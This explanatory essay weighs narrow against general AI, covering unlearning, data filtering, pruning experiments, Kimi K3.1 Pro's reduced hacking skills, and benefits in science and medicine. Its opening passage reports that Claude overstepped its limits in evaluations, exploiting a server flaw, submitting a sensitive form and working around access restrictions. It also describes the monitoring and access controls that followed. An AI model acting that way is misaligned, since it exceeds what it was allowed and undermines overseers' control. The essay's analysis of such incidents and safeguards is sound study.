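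Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder incidents. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on the pages and data it could reach. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the hacking exercises. The report collects examples and does not estimate how often such actions occur.

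None of this amounts to a system escaping human control. Nobody has reported that Claude was pursuing a long-term plan, and in the four cases with the configuration error it had false information about where it was. That excuse does not apply to the incidents involving the sensitive form or the restrictions. The incidents also suggest a limit to the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic has used them in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but incidents still occurred with later models, including Mythos 5 and, in the January case, an early version of Opus 4.6.

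### Control through deployment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this debate focuses too much on the model. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates what a system is capable of from the power people give it, and argues that society should concentrate on limiting that power. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Training can't supply that context, so they would rely more on defences outside the model, such as email filters.

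Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people would give a badly misaligned system important responsibilities. A company would first try it on less important work, where a system that took its instructions too literally or ignored the law would fail early. For systems already in use, they recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the access it needs.

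Anthropic responded to the incidents in much the same way, with two measures that don't require the model to have good goals. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that watches for models trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also cut off live web access during its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

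In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, who takes the danger of power-seeking AI seriously, agrees that people will control many aspects of how they build and empower such systems. The disagreement is about whether they will use that control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to extend a system's authority slowly, because unreliable products cost them money. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* predicts that competition will make imperfectly controlled agents attractive anyway. The incidents give some support to both sides. Restricting access was an effective remedy, but specialists in AI safety had left the access open. Early trials also give little warning about a system that behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise, the case that worries Aguirre most.

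If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the choice between narrow and general AI matters much less than the permissions a system is given. A hospital could safely use a general model that has access only to the appointment calendar. But permissions are easier to change than a network's abilities. An administrator can give the general model email access in a minute, whereas a network that only predicts protein structures would need extensive new training before it could write a persuasive message.

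## Whether strong narrow systems can be built without general ones

Narrowness could therefore be a more durable protection than permissions, but only if developers can build narrow systems that are good enough to use. They have done so for protein folding, chess and driving, but the best system in many other fields is general. Michaud and colleagues point out that the strongest models for mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. Most "specialised" models are general models with extra training in one field, which usually leaves most of their other abilities intact.

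A developer who wants a narrow system can train one from scratch on narrow data or start with a general model and remove what the task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried both approaches.

### A task that networks could not learn alone

The first experiment uses an artificial task about parity, which is whether a group of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. A few control bits in the input determine which task applies, and the network has to check the remaining data bits.

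A small version might have two control bits and six data bits. Task A concerns data bits 1, 2 and 5, and task B concerns bits 3, 4 and 6. Nobody gives the network this information, so it has to work it out from examples with correct answers. Suppose the data bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1:

| Control bits that are on | Data bits that count | Number of 1s | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | Odd |
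| B | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | Odd |
| A and B | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | Even |

In the last row, the network could find the parity of all six bits directly. It could also combine its answers to A and B, because two odd numbers add up to an even one.

The real experiment had 64 data bits and four component tasks of four bits each, so the combined task depended on 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the components and the combined task together, starting each from different random weights. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, usually within 200 million. They also trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

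Parity is hard to learn alone because a partial solution is useless. A network that uses 15 of the 16 relevant bits is still right only half the time, since the last bit can turn odd into even. Training works by small improvements, and there are almost none to find until the network has nearly the whole answer. Four-bit parity has the same problem on a much smaller scale. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network doesn't try them one by one, but the numbers give some idea of the difference in difficulty. Once the network has learned the four components, it only has to compute the parity of four values to solve the combined task.

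Michaud and colleagues suggest that one layer of the network computes the small parities and the next layer combines them. In support of this, networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, and more of them succeeded (27 of 40, compared with 19). Extra size doesn't explain the difference, because only 16 of 40 single-layer networks succeeded when widened to have as many weights as the deeper ones. But layering can't be the whole explanation, because even the single-layer networks did far better with broad training than the deeper ones did without it.

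### How much breadth a real task needs

This result could help explain why general models are so good at many narrow tasks. If a valuable skill depends on simpler ones, training on a wide range of data may teach the simpler skills first. Michaud and colleagues caution that their task is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know whether real tasks show similarly strong effects. They also note that developers can train self-driving cars without a broad collection of text.

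The "broad" training in this experiment also added only four tasks, all of them parts of the target task. The experiment therefore supports teaching a network the prerequisites of a skill, which is much less demanding than teaching it everything. A developer who knew the prerequisites could train a network on them and still end up with a fairly narrow system.

Many jobs are hard to train a narrow system for because nobody has a list of their prerequisites. A programmer who writes payroll software, for example, needs to understand code, tax rules, the customer's request and what an employer would consider a mistake. Training on text from every field can supply these prerequisites without anyone listing them. This suggests that narrow training should work best for self-contained tasks such as Go, and worst for jobs that draw on ordinary knowledge of the world.

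### Cutting a general model down

If broad training is necessary, developers might still be able to train a general model first and make a narrow one from it. There are three main ways to do this:

- Pruning removes parts of the network, such as individual neurons, usually followed by more training to repair the damage.
- Distillation trains a new, smaller network to reproduce the general model's output probabilities on the chosen task.
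- Unlearning changes the network's weights so that it loses a particular skill, without necessarily making the network smaller.

To choose which neurons to prune, Michaud and colleagues switch off each one in turn and measure how much the network's error on the wanted task changes. They then remove the neurons that change it least. This would work perfectly if each skill had its own neurons, but there is no particular reason to expect networks to be organised that way.

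They tested this on networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity tasks. They pruned each network as far as they could while keeping its skill at one family, allowing for a short period of repair training. In many networks, a little training could then bring back some of the skill they had meant to remove. The overlap between the two skills varied with the random starting weights, and in some networks they were separate enough for pruning to remove one completely.

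A penalty during further training can push a skill into fewer neurons. The one they used is:

penalty = sum over all neurons of √(sum of the squares of the neuron's weights)

Suppose a network has two neurons and needs two weights, 3 and 4. If both weights belong to the same neuron, the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5. If each neuron has one of them, it is 3 + 4 = 7. Concentrating the weights in one neuron and letting the other neuron's weights fall to zero therefore lowers the penalty. After Michaud and colleagues trained the parity networks on the wanted task with this penalty, they could prune the networks further, and the unwanted skill could no longer be recovered.

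### Handwritten digits and Python

They then compared methods on more natural tasks. The first was to recognise even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. The general network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. The goal was a small network that reached 97% on the even ones. For a given number of neurons, pruning the general network took fewer training examples than distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning could consistently meet the target with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

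The second task was to predict the next piece of text in Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model from Meta with about a billion weights, and then trained it further on Python. For comparison, they trained new networks of various sizes from scratch and distilled others from a larger Llama model. Pruning was again much more efficient for a given size and amount of training data. The researchers call this finding tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each model.

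These comparisons count only the data used to make the narrow model, not the enormous amount of text that Meta had used to train Llama. They show that pruning is a good choice for someone who already has a general model, but not that it is a more efficient way to get a Python model when no general model exists. Both pruning and distillation require somebody to build the general model first, which a strict version of the narrow-AI proposal would forbid. Aguirre's version would allow it if the general model were of moderate ability.

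To check their pruning method, the researchers removed some parts of Llama at random instead of choosing the least relevant ones. Random pruning did more damage at first, but, most surprisingly, the gap closed with further training. In one comparison, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. The carefully pruned model predicted Python as well as the original Llama after about 5,400 training steps, with an error score of about 1.3, while the randomly pruned model scored 1.301.

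This suggests that Llama has no set of "Python neurons" that one could keep while discarding the rest. However, the method for finding irrelevant parts was weak. Switching off each part of a large model in turn takes too long, so the researchers estimated each part's importance from how the error would change if its weights moved slightly. For neurons, the estimates had a 0.80 correlation with the true effects (on a logarithmic scale). For channels, the correlation was only 0.05, so choosing the "least relevant" channels was close to choosing at random. A better method might find more separation.

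Michaud and colleagues did not test what their pruned language models could still do outside Python. The experiments therefore show how to make a model smaller while keeping a chosen skill, but not whether the smaller model is narrow. If the remaining neurons support some ability in chemistry or persuasion, the model may have lost little of the breadth that worries supporters of narrow AI.

### Removing one skill after training

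For many safety purposes, developers may be content with a general model that lacks a few dangerous abilities, and don't need one that can do only one thing. Unlearning looks like a direct way to get such a model. It matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change, because an outsider can easily undo training that only teaches a model to refuse.

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) set three conditions for successfully removing a skill from a model. The model must lose the target skill, keep neighbouring skills and resist attempts to restore what it lost. They tested existing methods on models with up to 8 billion weights, using harmless targets such as geography, film directors and the programming language Perl. None of the methods met all three conditions.

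Some models that appeared to have forgotten a fact had only stopped stating it. They refused to answer a direct question about it, or did badly on one kind of test, but could still pick the right answer on another. A developer who used only the first kind of test would have concluded that unlearning had worked.

When Proud and Fram edited all the layers of a network to remove its skill at Perl, that skill declined slowly and then collapsed. In one run, the share of programs that worked fell from 46% to 11% in six training steps, which left little chance to stop at the right point. In three of five other runs, the model lost too much of its skill at Bash, another programming language, before its skill at Perl fell to the target. Editing a single layer was more precise and removed enough of the Perl skill without excessive damage in all five runs. But in every case, at least half of the lost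 skill returned after very little retraining.

Proud and Fram also tried four methods meant to locate a skill or fact inside the network. These either did no better than untargeted edits or gave inconclusive results in comparisons with edits at random places. This is similar to the result for random pruning of Llama, and suggests that finding where a large model stores a skill remains a basic obstacle. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training can't yet justify releasing an open-weight model that would otherwise be dangerous.

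### Keeping material out of the training data

Developers can instead try to prevent a model from learning something. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights after removing documents related to biological threats. They first searched the documents for a list of technical terms, and about 92% passed this check. For the rest, they compared two policies. The stricter one discarded them all. The more lenient one, which they applied only in the last stage of training, kept those that a small AI classifier judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

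The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version that rated each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, such as reading comprehension and common sense.

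The filtered models were also fairly resistant to learning the removed material later. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of that kind of text, while earlier defences had failed after less than a tenth as much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still not much training, and that anyone equipped to do a hundred steps could probably do thousands. They think good data may be harder to obtain. The harmless collection of documents they used was part of a project that cost more than $200,000.

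However, the filtered models did well on questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A model connected to a search engine might therefore find and use some of what its developers left out of its training data. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack.

Deleting whole documents also wastes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual words and phrases, trying to make models ignorant of medicine but not of biology. Because "virus" can refer to a disease or to a computer program, they used a classifier to identify medical tokens from their context, then replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

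Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting whole documents instead reduced the equivalent computing power by a factor of only about 30. The 7,000-fold model scored near chance on two tests based on medical exams, lost a little skill in biology, and lost none that the researchers could detect in other subjects. One filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The effect of filtering grew with the size of the model, although Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn from the few examples the filter misses.

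In one experiment, models trained on data with medical words removed were taught to refuse medical questions. They refused them twice as often as unfiltered models given the same refusal training, without refusing ordinary requests more often. This is surprising, because a model that knows little about a subject might be expected to have trouble recognising and avoiding it. But the filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so this approach would not help a developer who wanted to permit some medical topics and block others.

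### Giving unwanted knowledge its own neurons

Filtering depends on labelling data correctly, which is difficult when a training set contains hundreds of millions of documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) propose a method that works even when some labels are wrong. Before training, they reserve a small group of neurons for the unwanted subject. When the network trains on text labelled as covering that subject, only the weights of the reserved neurons can change. When it trains on text known to be harmless, those neurons are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label can change any part of the network. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

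This method decides in advance which neurons will hold a skill, which addresses the problem that Michaud and colleagues found with pruning. Much of the unlabelled text on the unwanted subject also affects mainly the reserved neurons, probably because those neurons already handle that subject. The method can therefore remove some knowledge that came from documents the filter missed.

Shilov and colleagues used it to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to catch up with one that had never lost the subject:

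| Method | Text needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles | 92 million tokens |
| Reserving neurons for biology, then deleting them | 92 million tokens |

The reserved neurons gave about the same protection as the strictest filter, with less loss of other knowledge. Training took about 6% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge. The method is promising but untested on leading models, since this model had only 254 million weights.

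In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To reach an unfiltered model's level, a billion-weight model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one trained on filtered text alone.

All these methods leave a general model with a gap in its knowledge, not a narrow one. To make a system that is good only at Python, developers would have to filter out nearly everything else. That would amount to training from scratch on narrow data, and the model might lack the simpler skills that good programming depends on.

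### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied this kind of filtering to a model hundreds of times larger, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is an open-weight successor to Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion weights. Moonshot had found that the new model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to train it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

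Moonshot compared versions of the model on its own test of exploiting real software flaws, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The model's developers deliberately removed material on hacking. This doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

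One reason may be that hacking depends largely on skills that are also useful for ordinary programming. Someone who exploits a flaw has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does and test ideas until one works. Moonshot kept training the model in all these skills. This resembles the parity experiment, in which networks learned the combined task much more easily if they had already learned its components. Medicine may be easier to remove because much of it consists of particular facts about drugs and diseases, which can't be inferred from other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text.

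The timing of the cuts may matter too. Maier says the new model was built on the same base as Kimi K3, and Moonshot removed the material only from later stages of training. The base model could already solve a third of the tasks, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of filtering out hacking from the beginning. It does show that late filtering can have a modest effect on a skill closely related to one the developer wants to keep.

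### Many skills or one method

Michaud and colleagues end by asking what makes general models intelligent. Such a model may have learned a huge number of separate skills, each with its own circuit (a group of connected parts that does a particular job). If so, developers should be able to move the circuits for one task into a smaller network, even if the circuits are tangled together and hard to find. Alternatively, the model may rely mainly on a single method of thinking that it applies to every subject. A narrow system might then need to contain that method to be as good as a general one.

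The evidence so far is mixed. Removing medicine from a model's training does little harm to its performance in other subjects, as one would expect if much of its knowledge is separate. The parity networks also learned distinct component skills before combining them. But filtering had a much smaller effect on Kimi's hacking, which suggests that programming and hacking overlap a lot. GPT-6's success at unfamiliar games is also easier to explain if it has some general way of learning, although it could be combining many skills it already had.

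Both accounts could be partly right, with a general ability to reason drawing on a large store of separate facts. Developers could then remove the facts about a subject without removing the ability to reason about it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models behaved roughly this way. They lacked the answers to questions about biological threats but could use a passage that contained them. A system narrowed this way would stay narrow only until someone gave it the missing information.

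A more direct test would be to reduce a leading general model to a single demanding job, then measure how well it does that job and what else it can still learn to do. If the reduced model matched the original but could not easily learn other jobs, this would be strong evidence that the skills are separate. Repeated failures to produce such a model would be weaker evidence that the skills rely on a single method, because researchers might not yet have found a good way to separate them.

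## What would be given up by building only narrow systems

Building only narrow AI means giving up whatever only a general system can do well. Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little". In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he points out that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and that some of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow. He also thinks the world has enough experts. Better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because human physicists would make good use of better tools.

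He admits that curing all diseases would take longer this way, and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that medical advances would be of little use if AI led to war or the collapse of society. Because he doesn't intend the restriction to be permanent, he thinks it would only delay any benefits unique to AGI.

How much would be lost depends on how strict the rule is. Aguirre would keep general models of moderate ability, so an office worker could still ask one to draft a letter or fix a spreadsheet. A rule that allowed only narrow systems would ban those models too.

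### AlphaFold and hurricane forecasts

AlphaFold fits Aguirre's picture of experts with better tools. In 2024, a team that included Andrea Pauli's laboratory in Vienna used a version of it to study how sperm attach to eggs. Biologists already knew two of the sperm proteins involved. AlphaFold predicted that a third, little-studied protein called TMEM81 joins them, and experiments then showed that male zebrafish and mice need it to be fertile. People chose the question and did the experiments, but they used AlphaFold's prediction to decide which protein to test.

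An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, suggests that scientists who use AlphaFold submit over 40% more new experimental protein structures. Some of that difference may reflect which scientists adopt new tools. Approved medicines are still a poor test of AlphaFold's usefulness, because developing a drug usually takes ten years or more.

Success can be measured more directly in weather forecasting, because a storm's actual track is soon known. Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google DeepMind's hurricane model had beaten the official US track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. The figures covered the Atlantic and Pacific up to 6 September. The model had also beaten the official forecasts at most lead times the year before.

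DeepMind trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. It predicts the weather a short time ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one, repeating this up to 15 days ahead. A 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, so forecasters can run the model 1,000 times and see how often each outcome occurs. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

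Human forecasters still add something. The model only matched the official forecasts of storm strength, and its track predictions can jump from one run to the next, which matters to an official deciding whether to evacuate an island. It had the smallest average error for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

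These comparisons with people and other forecasting programs show that a narrow system can be extremely useful, but not that a general one couldn't do the job. Weather is also an unusually good subject for narrow AI because there are decades of measurements. Even here, some extra breadth helped. Forecasters used to need global models for a storm's track and detailed local ones for its strength, but DeepMind's single model learned both.

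### Protein design

General and specialised systems are closer in protein design. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that OpenAI's designs had an 11% success rate in the laboratory, below the 19% reported in the original paper on the specialised model RFdiffusion. Even the 11% depended partly on specialised models, which supplied the amino acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and helped pick the candidates.

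On tests that a computer scores, OpenAI's general models did better, according to the figures that oaoage collected:

| Task | Specialised model | OpenAI's general models |
|---|---|---|
| Small binding proteins (laboratory) | RFdiffusion: 19% | 10.9% |
| Building around a fixed fragment (computer) | RFdiffusion: 27.8% | 43.7% |
| Matching a chosen overall fold (computer) | Proteina: 17.1% | 18.9% |
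| Fitting a small molecule to a protein (computer) | DiffDock-L: 50% | 93% |

The computer-scored results deserve less weight. Some of the general models' success may come from memorized training data. The 43.7% came from an unreleased research model, while GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion on three-dimensional design. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes an earlier OpenAI protein model, also calls such tests "often of limited value", because nobody knows whether a better score means a more useful protein.

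The laboratory figures are hard to compare too, because they come from separate experiments. GPT-6.2's 35 successes included 18 on one target and only one on another, so the choice of targets matters a lot. Its designs produced five successes against PD-L1, a protein that helps some tumours hide from the immune system. If OpenAI divided its 322 designs equally among the five targets, that would be a success rate of about 8%. *ProteoCraft* (2026), which presents a dedicated protein-design method, reports 29 successes out of 35 on the same target. But *ProtDBench* (2026) warns that it is unclear how much of the reported differences in this field comes from the models and how much from the way researchers evaluate them. The laboratory evidence favours specialised systems for now, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

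### Mathematics

In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialized ones. DeepMind's AlphaProof, a specialized system, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It learned by attempting millions of problems and reinforcing the attempts that Lean accepted. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

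A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six new problems. They read the questions in English and finished within the students' time limit of two 4.5-hour sessions. OpenAI described its model as a general reasoning model not built for the contest. Specialized systems were still competitive. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, which says it is pursuing "mathematical superintelligence", also solved five, and a computer could check its proofs.

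The best-known systems of 2026 are more general still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports new records on a range of mathematics and science tests for a model that can also use ordinary software and learn unfamiliar games. General models, often working in teams of agents, have moved on from contests to open research problems.

Aguirre's argument suggests that narrow AI should do well in mathematics, since a proof is either right or wrong. AlphaProof did well, but it was not purely narrow. Its developers used Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean so that it had enough to practise on. General models, in turn, often use Lean to check their work. A rule against general AI would leave mathematicians with Lean and whatever narrow systems could be trained without a general model. Those would still be valuable, but they probably wouldn't match what mathematicians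 have now.

### Whether medicine is short of intelligence

The largest benefits claimed for AGI are medical. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs as millions of copies. He guesses that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which might eliminate most cancers and double the human lifespan.

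Amodei calls AlphaFold a proof of principle, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain". He expects much more from a "virtual biologist" that would do everything a biologist does, including inventing new methods and telling people or robots which experiments to run. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks talent is the main limit on these discoveries, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

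Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, disagrees about what is in short supply. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), she argues that medicine already has plenty of brilliant scientists, yet the number of new drugs approved each year has stayed flat for decades. She blames unreliable data, slow trials, outdated regulation and poor incentives. By her figures, 97% of treatments that cure mice fail in people. She says patients still can't get halicin, an antibiotic that AI helped discover and researchers validated in 2020, because antibiotics make so little money.

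The US cancer death rate, adjusted for age, fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022, so Javorsky overstates part of her case when she describes cancer mortality as largely flat. Amodei's figure of about 2% a year is closer, although the average decline over that period was about 1.3%. But much of the improvement came from less smoking and earlier detection, which supports Javorsky's broader point that better health doesn't always require a brilliant discovery.

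Amodei and Javorsky disagree partly about time. Suppose a treatment takes ten years to develop, three for working out what to try and seven for experiments and trials. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the treatment would still take seven years, so development would be only 1.4 times as fast. Amodei accepts that each project has a minimum delay, but he relies on running many projects at once. Ten times as many projects could produce ten times as many treatments, with enough laboratories and volunteers. He also expects very effective drugs to need shorter trials, as the COVID vaccines did when regulators approved them in nine months. Javorsky points out that COVID takes about two weeks to run its course, while chronic diseases take decades.

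For slow diseases, Javorsky and Amodei both want better biomarkers, measurements that show early on whether a treatment is working. Javorsky calls finding them the most valuable technical problem in medicine, and Amodei suspects that lifespan research most needs reliable biomarkers of ageing. They disagree on whether finding biomarkers requires a virtual biologist.

A recent experiment gives some support to both Amodei and Javorsky. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of genetic material that stick to a chosen molecule, in three rounds, receiving laboratory results between rounds. Against thrombin, a protein involved in blood clotting, none of the 167 designs in the first round worked, but 54 of 208 (26%) did in the second and 131 of 311 (42%) in the third. Against another protein, myoglobin, the success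 rate went from 10% to 4% and then to 34%. The rate dipped when the researchers began excluding strands that stuck to things other than the target. The agents became far better designers by taking part in the research, as Amodei would expect. But they needed new measurements to improve, and Javorsky says biology lacks these.

Javorsky's argument also applies to narrow AI. If money and trials are holding up cures, better drug-design software will face the same obstacles. She would fund AI for specific medical purposes, including searching for new uses of existing drugs and speeding up trials and their approval. Some of that work involves reading papers, patient records and regulations, so it would probably rely on general language models. Her plan fits Aguirre's broad idea of Tool AI better than a rule that allows only narrow systems.

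Amodei's forecast describes what might happen "if everything goes right". A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly better than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. If it kept improving, people would face the hardest problems of control during the same years he expects the cures.

### Whether the benefits come without the danger

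In February 2026, Guy Raveh suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum that society could have AI's benefits without most of the danger by speeding up work on systems like AlphaFold and slowing down work on language models. He argued that most of AI's scientific advances seem to have come from systems like AlphaFold, while language models had caused most of the problems. He was commenting on an essay by Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work.

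Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, replied on 21 March that AlphaFold would do much less for human health than general agents that can replace workers in many jobs. Medical progress needs factories, supply chains and hospitals as well as discoveries. Spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have made MRI scanners widespread, he argues, because they also needed an industry that could make liquid helium on a large scale. Javorsky likewise thinks discoveries are not enough, but Barnett concludes that people need AI that can do all the other work. He believes the danger of general agents therefore can't be separated from their benefit, because "their utility is precisely what makes them risky".

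Amodei's writing fits this view, since *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on the risks, uses the same definition of powerful AI as his essay on the benefits. GPT-6 Astra, a current example, set records in mathematics and also scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, a skill that OpenAI says can help defenders as well.

Barnett is largely right about skills, because planning and programming are useful for good and bad purposes alike. But danger also depends on a system's goals and on what it has access to. An agent that deceives its operators is more dangerous than an honest one and no more useful to them. An agent that runs a laboratory may be almost as useful there without internet access. Developers can therefore reduce some of the danger without giving up an equal share of the benefit. This supports making general AI safer more than it supports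 making AI narrow, because narrowing a system removes useful skills along with the dangerous ones.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay in building AGI if it cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He says a ten-year delay would cause nearly a billion deaths. That figure is too high, because about 62 million people die each year from all causes, or about 620 million in a decade, and AGI would not save all of them.

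A simple calculation shows how narrow AI affects this trade-off. If only the 8.2 billion or so people now alive count, a year's delay breaks even when it reduces the probability of extinction by:

62 million × *f* ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.75% × *f*

Here *f* is the share of deaths that AGI would prevent and narrow systems would not. Suppose AGI could prevent half of all deaths and narrow systems a fifth. Then *f* is 0.3, and a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.23 percentage points. As narrow systems improve, *f* shrinks and waiting becomes easier to justify. The calculation assumes that AGI would start saving lives at once, which favors building it sooner. It also leaves out future generations, following Barnett, who thinks nobody can predict such distant effects. Counting them usually makes the case for waiting much stronger.

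### Superintelligence in a single field

Some companies say they can avoid this choice by building AI that is superhuman in one field. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to pursue "humanist superintelligence". He described systems with limited autonomy that would solve particular problems, mostly within one domain. His examples were medical diagnosis, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone. But a companion that helps people learn, work and make decisions is not really a narrow system.

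His medical example was also less specialised than it sounded. Microsoft had tested a program called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The program received a short description of a patient, then chose questions to ask and tests to order before giving a diagnosis. It had a language model play five doctors, including one who proposed diagnoses and another who challenged them. With OpenAI's general-purpose model o3, it was right in up to 85.5% of cases. Twenty-one doctors averaged 20%, although they were not allowed to look anything up or consult colleagues.

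But o3, a general model, got about 79% right without Microsoft's specialised program, which added at most seven percentage points. A strict rule against general AI would therefore have ruled out this "medical superintelligence" as well. Microsoft had also started training its own general language models, beginning with MAI-1-preview in August 2025.

OpenAI's specialised models have similar origins. It worked with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences to build GPT-4b micro, a protein model, from a smaller version of its general model GPT-4o. GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model it released in April 2026, scored 75% on a test of biological data analysis, compared with 73% for the general GPT-5.4. This two-point difference may matter to a drug company, but it suggests that the general model already had most of the ability.

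AlphaFold and DeepMind's hurricane model are better examples of superhuman ability in a single field. Each works with a particular kind of scientific data, and neither can hold a conversation. Doctors have to talk to patients and make sense of whatever they mention, which may be why the medical systems start from language models.

### Why companies prefer one model for everything

A general model spreads its cost over many uses. Suppose a company could train one for $1 billion, or train specialised models for $10 million per task. The specialised models would be cheaper for fewer than 100 tasks, but for 1,000 tasks the general model would save $9 billion. The company also doesn't have to know in advance what customers want, because they can try the model on their own work. Each improvement to the model reaches all of them at once.

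Specialised models can still be the cheaper choice when a task is common enough, because small models cost less to run. If a general model costs one cent per request and a specialised one a tenth of a cent, a specialised model that costs $1 million to build pays for itself after about 111 million requests. A bank that checks every card payment for fraud will soon reach that number, but a law firm that reviews a few thousand contracts a year never will. Most office tasks are closer in volume to the law firm's.

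The greatest attraction of AGI is the chance to replace workers. A company can charge for part of the time a tool saves, but it can charge up to an employee's salary for a complete substitute. Aguirre thinks AI companies are after this, and that they hope to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion in annual output. He expects that if governments capped the size of models, the same companies would invest in making smaller systems better and more specialised. They probably would, but the potential revenue would be smaller.

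A system's revenue is a poor measure of how much good it does. Scientists can use AlphaFold's database for free, and DeepMind has given away the code and weights of its hurricane model, so neither benefit produces much revenue. Governments and charities could pay for more systems like these, but they would have to decide which problems to work on, and someone would have to collect the data for each one.

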